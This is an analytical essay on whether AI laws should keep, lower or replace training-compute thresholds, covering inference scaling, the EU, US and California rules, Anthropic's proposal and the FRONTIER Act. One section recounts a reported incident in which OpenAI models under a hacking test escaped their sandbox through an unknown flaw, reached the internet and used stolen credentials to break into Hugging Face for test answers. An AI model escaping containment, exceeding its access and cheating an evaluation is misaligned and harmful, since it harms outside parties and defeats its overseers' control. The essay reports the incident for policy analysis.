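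The gain depends as much on the task as on the method. Ord expects the largest gains where answers are easy to check and where people need long, methodical thought, as in mathematics and programming. Gains are much smaller on questions that people answer by intuition. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, unless the model can look it up.

### Ord's argument and the importance of the base model

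Ord argues that inference scaling could defeat rules based on training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Few people could afford that for every question, but a user might do it for a few important ones. Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how people use the model, and the current rules are meant to identify dangerous models rather than dangerous uses.

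Some of the other effects Ord describes would make governance easier. If a new model needs 100 times more inference per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. Stolen or openly released models would be less valuable, because whoever runs them still has to pay for the inference. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. But inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, so tracking the largest data centers would reveal less.

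Ord also worries that a company could use inference to train much stronger models and keep them to itself, since Ord reads the EU's duties as beginning only when a company deploys a model. Ansari, however, cites a legal analysis that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, though how the duties would apply remains largely unsettled. In guidelines published after Ord's paper, the Commission also expects developers to report a planned run above the threshold before pretraining begins.

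One reply to Ord is that most of these gains still depend on a heavily trained base model. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. RL made the larger models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try, but hardly changed how often they solved it at least once in 16 tries. More pretraining often improved that second measure more than RL did. They found a similar link between pretraining loss and later performance in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL at Cursor.

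This evidence shows that pretraining matters, but not that the base model must be above a legal threshold. The developer can also use a base model that someone else trained. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson model on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the additional training took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and raised the average score on the paper's tests from 73.0 to 78.5, compared with 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the tests cover legal work, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

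The reported compute is probably too high. It is based on 85% utilization in one of the two largest stages, more than the 80% that the Allen Institute measured on a similar chip multiplying by zeros. At 30% utilization in every stage, the total would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither figure includes Alibaba's pretraining. Assuming that used 36 trillion tokens, it took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the combined total would still be less than half the EU's threshold.

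### Possible rules for inference

The EU and US thresholds described earlier depend only on training compute, and Ansari finds in *Beyond Training* that the UK's emerging code for advanced AI doesn't attach duties to inference either. In an earlier study of hardware controls, Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. The table shows some examples.

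| Possible requirement | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Record the tokens each request uses, including hidden reasoning | in use |
| Identify customers and keep traceable request records | in use |
| Limit how fast a customer can send requests | in use |
| Suspend or shut down a running deployment | in use |
| Prove which model ran, using a protected area of the chip | 2 to 3 years |
| Prove mathematically that a stated model produced an answer | 5 to 10 years |
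| Measure the electricity each request uses | speculative |

Token records would let a regulator estimate inference compute. For example, generating a billion tokens with a model that has 50 billion active parameters takes about 10^20 FLOP. But the regulator would need to know that parameter count, which many developers keep secret. A provider could also misstate which model it ran, and a customer could split a large job among many accounts. Detailed records of individual questions would intrude on users' privacy far more than a record of one training run does.

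"In use" means that providers have the technology for their own purposes, such as billing, not that an inspector could rely on it. Ansari judges none of the 20 measures adequate against a provider with a government's resources. Most also depend on a company that runs the model for others, so they are much less effective when people run an open model on their own chips.

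## Whether to keep, lower or replace compute thresholds

A count of training operations leaves out the computation a model uses to answer customers, and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. In 2026, companies, members of Congress and the state of California argued over whether AI laws should still depend on such counts and, if so, where to set the threshold.

### The case for a first filter

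Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a trigger for examining a model more closely. What examiners find should then determine which rules apply. The aim is for governments to know about the most capable models and be able to act if one turns out to be dangerous. Other laws can deal with harms that depend on how people use a model.

Because developers know a model's training compute in advance, they can secure the model against theft while it is still in training. Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold spares small developers, who can't afford large runs, and is hard to evade. A developer can manipulate a benchmark score without changing a model's general ability, but cutting compute usually makes the model worse.

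The cost argument is strong. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million.

The weakest argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they are hard to evade. Heim and Koessler make this claim only for a given architecture and algorithm, and developers can change both. Developers can also distill a stronger model or move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and either can give a model below the threshold the abilities of one above it. These methods also save money, so developers have a reason to use them even if they aren't trying to avoid the law.

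### The case against it

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, a company that builds language models, sets out the opposing view. It draws on *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab. Cohere disputes two assumptions behind thresholds: that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk.

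Cohere points to better data, fine-tuning, new architectures and text generated by stronger models as sources of capability. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model outperforms Falcon-180B. That comparison exaggerates the point, because training compute depends on tokens as well as parameters, and a small model can train on far more text. Alibaba's newer Qwen model is better evidence, because it beat an older Qwen model while using a tenth of the training compute.

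But compute is still informative about models from the same period. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters a great deal for a model just below the threshold, but little for one a hundred times below it. Over several years, algorithmic efficiency improves by much more than that.

Cohere notes that the training data, the developer's safety work and the setting in which people use a model all affect its risk. The 2023 US executive order made some allowance for training data by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Examiners can consider a developer's safety work once a model crosses the threshold, but they can't do anything about a specialized model that stays below it.

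Cohere's complaint that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds is out of date, since Epoch AI now lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Its complaint that it is unclear how to count compute still applies to the US state laws. Cohere's proposed remedies include changing the thresholds over time and using other measures alongside compute. Both are compatible with using compute as a first filter.

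In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, arguing that a focus on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold for federal law. The proposed duties would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

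The difference between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matters for Anthropic's products. According to co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models may therefore not count as frontier models under the state laws.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 is far below the frontier. In October, after a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked, he posted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reports that in November he added that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established companies.

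Most of this objection does not apply to the June text. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would have no duties under it, however much compute its models took. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise describes the scope as a small number of companies. The money conditions mostly determine which developers are covered, because nearly any developer with a $1 billion research budget could pass 10^25. A $14 million training run would take less than 2% of that budget.

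However, Sacks's October post was about the draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s account of the bill mentions the 10^25 threshold but no revenue or spending condition. If the bill had neither condition, Sacks would have a point, since it might cover any startup that could pay for a $14 million run.

The draft also looks harder to update than the June framework. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could impose stricter rules.

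### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 and adds two tiers based on money. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing the model and tell the government about serious incidents.

A "large" developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. For a "very large" developer, the amounts are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These companies must also retain a licensed organization to assess their safety measures continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves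 at tech pace*, puts about five companies in the top tier.

The July bill added the spending test because a June draft relied on revenue alone. Under that draft, a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the July bill for fixing this, but the fix is partial because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. Such a laboratory would have the basic duties but wouldn't need a safety plan or an audit. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully, since meeting either condition is enough.

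The table applies the proposals and California's current law to four invented developers.

| Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act (July) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $50 million | no duties | no duties | no duties |
| 8 × 10^25 | $6 billion | $5 billion | all duties | no duties | no duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | none | $2 billion | all duties | basic duties | basic duties |
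| 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $400 million | no duties | basic duties | basic duties |

The second row shows the main weakness of a 10^26 threshold. A rich developer with efficient methods could lead the field without having any duties. If one of its models did exceed the threshold, the developer would have to apply its safety plan only to that model, because the FRONTIER Act limits the plan to frontier models. The last row shows a weakness in Anthropic's version, which would exempt a small company even if it developed a very large model.

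The bill would let a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms before raising them. Yet better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

The bill went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Unlike the July bill, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

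### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for downloading software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and used stolen credentials to get in. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

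California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and sources differ on why. McCandlish wrote on December 4 that a November report by the state found that the 10^26 threshold kept incidents like this one out of scope. KQED instead points to the law's definition of a reportable incident, which covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED says this definition excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

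KQED's explanation is enough on its own. An incident is reportable only if the model is above the threshold and the event fits the definition. Nothing in KQED's account suggests that the intrusion injured anyone or did catastrophic damage, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report it even if training the models had taken 10^27 FLOP. The threshold could also have exempted the incident, but only if all the models involved were below 10^26 FLOP, and KQED gives no compute figures for them.

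Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have made the intrusion reportable. Anthropic's June framework probably wouldn't have either, because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, so it would have covered the intrusion if one of the models was above 10^26.

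OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### California's two reviews

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in response to an order from Governor Newsom, with advice from four outside experts. The order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security measures.

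The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a summary of the report, lists its main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, which the state could order in an emergency.
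- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The call for broader incident reporting fits KQED's explanation. The call for standards that apply to all AI companies suggests that the state also thinks the law's scope is too narrow. But none of the listed recommendations mentions the 10^26 threshold, so the summary doesn't confirm the finding that McCandlish attributes to the report.

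A separate review could lead to a change in the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations, so any change now needs a new law. They did so to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

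The California Department of Technology lists what it must consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to match a federal definition where it fits the purpose of California's law
- comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how simple the test is to apply
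- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result

These criteria favor a count of operations over most alternatives, but they hardly help in choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, which are equally simple and equally hard to verify. That choice depends more on the review's stated aim of covering models "at the frontier" of AI development. If several leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, the current threshold no longer meets that aim. A federal law with a threshold of 10^26 would be a reason to keep it.

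The definition of a reportable incident is also not among the three definitions the review must cover, so the review doesn't have to address why the Hugging Face case went unreported. The department considers only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, which was before the intrusion and McCandlish's disclosure.

### Five possible repairs

The proposals for fixing compute thresholds address different gaps and need different evidence.

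| Repair | Gap it addresses | What someone must measure | Who can check it | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | better algorithms | operations, and the average yearly gain in efficiency | inspectors with training logs; outside researchers for the gain | before training |
| Effective compute | differences between developers' algorithms | operations, and each developer's own multiplier | hardly anyone outside the company | roughly before training, better afterward |
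| Capability tests | algorithms, distillation and extra inference | performance on dangerous tasks | evaluators with access to the model | during or after training |
| Revenue or spending | efficient models from large developers | company finances | auditors and tax authorities | before training |
| Cap on research compute | the speed of algorithmic progress | how a company divides its chips' work | inspectors with the cluster's logs | after each reporting period |

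#### Scheduled revision

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of capability must fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations should drop to 10^24 after two years. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per H100-hour, so the law would soon cover universities and small companies. Regulators would also have to choose a rate of efficiency growth, and estimates differ widely.

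If the aim is to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. That keeps the number of covered models manageable, but each increase exempts models as capable as ones the law used to cover. This approach also assumes that the leading models keep using more compute, and Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that some don't.

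The EU's AI Act lists better hardware as another reason to revise its threshold. Heim and Koessler call this somewhat misplaced, because a faster chip makes an operation cheaper without making it more useful. But hardware prices matter if the threshold is meant to spare small developers, since cheaper chips let more of them exceed it.

Revisions can also come too slowly. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years, and a new threshold can't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. If methods improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 300-fold over those two and a half years.

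#### Thresholds in effective compute

A regulator could instead multiply each model's operations by the efficiency of its developer's methods. If every developer used the same official multiplier, this would have the same effect as scheduled revision. A multiplier of 10 with a threshold of 10^26 covers the same models as a threshold of 10^25 with no multiplier. The approach differs from scheduled revision only if each developer has its own multiplier.

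Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its own models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. A company can do this because it knows its earlier methods and can compare new models with old ones. A wrong multiplier also has modest consequences, because it only makes the company test somewhat too early or too late.

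A law based on effective compute would need a figure that outsiders could check, but estimates of efficiency growth are too uncertain to provide one. For example, a law might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to 2024 methods. A model trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the threshold if efficiency had grown threefold a year (1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute) but above it if efficiency had grown tenfold a year (2 × 10^26 FLOP).

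To settle the question, a regulator would have to repeat small training runs with old and new methods, using the developer's secret techniques. Even then, the result might not hold for large runs.

#### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do doesn't require knowing how it gained the ability. Anthropic's framework suggests moving toward a capability threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The European Commission already has a version of this approach in its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

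A test result still depends on compute, because many models score higher with more inference per question. A legal test would have to specify how much inference the model may use and which tools it has. A test that allows too little inference would miss what a determined user could do with the same model.

Test results also come late. A developer can test a partly trained model, but should already have protected it against theft by then. Testing is risky too, since the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test of hacking ability.

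The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. The Anthropic draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes a legal researcher's warning that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a proposed SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies.

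Capability tests could replace compute as the basis for strict duties. But nobody can run them on every new model, so regulators would still need an easy way to decide which ones to test.

#### Revenue and spending

Rules based on a company's size can cover every strong model that a large developer makes, including those trained with few operations. Revenue and spending are also much easier to verify than operations, because auditors already check companies' accounts. Both figures are usually available before a training run starts.

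Spending is a better measure of what a developer could do than a compute count for a single model, because it includes the failed experiments and teacher models that the count leaves out. Many algorithmic gains come from that work. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million hours, or about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization.

But companies have some freedom in how they label spending. For example, a company that uses the same data center for research and customer service must divide the cost between them. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts AI development spending however the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes, which closes one way of hiding it, but the definition has no rule for dividing shared costs.

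Rules based on company size don't cover small developers that catch up later. As algorithms improve, a company spending far less than the proposed thresholds can train a model that only the leaders could afford a few years before. Combining a size test with a low compute threshold is therefore a suitable way to regulate the leading companies, which usually reach new capabilities first. To cover the developers that follow, regulators would need capability tests or controls on how people use models.

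#### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute is meant to slow algorithmic progress, whereas the other repairs respond to it. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker proposed limiting the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent organizations would verify monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

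The effect of such a cap depends on whether it counts chip-hours or operations. Suppose a company divides its chips' time equally between research, at 35% utilization, and serving customers, at 7%. Research then takes 50% of the chip-hours but 83% of the operations, so a 60% cap on research would permit this division only if it counted chip-hours. Chip-hours are easier to verify because cloud companies and cluster software already record them.

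Inspectors would also need to know the purpose of each job. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. Using a model to write training software is also inference, but it is the kind of work the bill is about. Electricity readings can't separate these uses, so inspectors would have to rely on the company's internal logs and trust the company to label its jobs honestly.

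A cap set as a share of a company's compute also permits more research as the company grows. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, about half of them for research and development. If a cap had cut that share to a quarter of the total, the chips left for research could still have performed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. OpenAI's total compute had grown 17-fold in two years, and at that pace its research compute would return to its earlier level in about six months.

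The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set limits, including absolute ones, on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 30-fold in that time.
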